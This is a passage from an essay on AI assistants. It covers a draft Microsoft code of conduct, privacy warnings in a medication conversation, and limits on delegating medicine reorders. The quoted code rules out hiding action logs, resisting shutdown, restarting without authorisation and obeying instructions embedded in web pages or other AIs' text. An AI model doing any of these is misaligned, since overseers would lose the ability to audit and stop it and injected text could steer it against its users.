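- It stops at an agreed condition and doesn't restart without fresh authorisation.
- It never hides its record of actions from human auditors or resists being stopped.
- It treats text from web pages, files and other AI systems as carrying no authority by default.
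- It fails at a task if success would mean a significant breach of the code.

An outsider could test most of these, unlike a general promise to be careful. But the draft has had no effect on any model so far. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft is not yet training on it and plans to publish a revision towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. Hennis also points out that it covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not the models from other companies that Microsoft hosts. A person using a Microsoft product may not know which kind is answering.

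The code ranks above the policies of the business that deploys the model, which rank above the user's preferences. A pharmacy chain could therefore configure its assistant to ask for more information than a patient wants to give, as long as the code doesn't forbid it. Rules for models leave this conflict to contracts and the law.

### When the responses conflict

Good responses to reliance, disclosure and delegation can get in each other's way, even in a single conversation about two pills.

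Suppose 1,000 patients ask about the combination, and a past addiction changes the answer for 50 of them. Without a warning, 40 of the 50 mention the addiction. With a notice that reads "Do not share sensitive health information", only 20 do, so 20 more people get advice that doesn't account for it. If one in ten of those 20 is harmed as a result, the notice leads to two people being harmed. If each disclosure had a 1% chance of leaking in a traceable form, the notice also prevents 0.2 leaks on average. The figures are invented and the harms aren't equivalent, but the example shows how a privacy measure that seems sensible can do more harm than it prevents.

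A warning about names would avoid most of this. The assistant can also give a conditional answer, saying that the two drugs are safe together for most people, but not for someone who has been dependent on painkillers, who should speak to a pharmacist first. The patient can apply that to herself without disclosing anything. This works for two or three conditions, but with fifteen the answer would be as long as the leaflet in the box, and a direct question would serve her better.

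If the patient does tell the assistant about her addiction, its reply can begin with her recovery and sound as if it came from someone who knows her. Personal framing swayed people in the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, and the patient might likewise accept a doubtful answer because it seems to be about her. The assistant should use the addiction to decide what to advise, not to make the advice more persuasive. It can explain what difference the detail made, for example that it ruled out one drug but didn't change the usual dose of the other. If the detail made no difference, the assistant has no reason to mention it.

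After fifty good answers about medicines, the patient may feel she can let the assistant reorder hers whenever she runs low. Biswas and colleagues found that people carry beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Yet fifty correct answers are almost no evidence that it will order the right quantity. Only a record of orders can show that, and building one takes longer than people expect. If the assistant gets 2% of orders wrong, the chance that its first 30 are all correct is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. After 30 faultless orders, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its error rate is still close to 10%.

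The assistant shouldn't use its record on medical questions to ask for more authority, and it shouldn't suggest standing permission just after a helpful answer, when the user is most likely to agree. It could offer a narrower arrangement in which it reorders the same drug at the same dose from the same pharmacy, up to a fixed price, for three months. If her doctor changes the dose, the permission ends and the assistant asks her again, because whether the drug is still safe with the other drug she takes is a new medical question.
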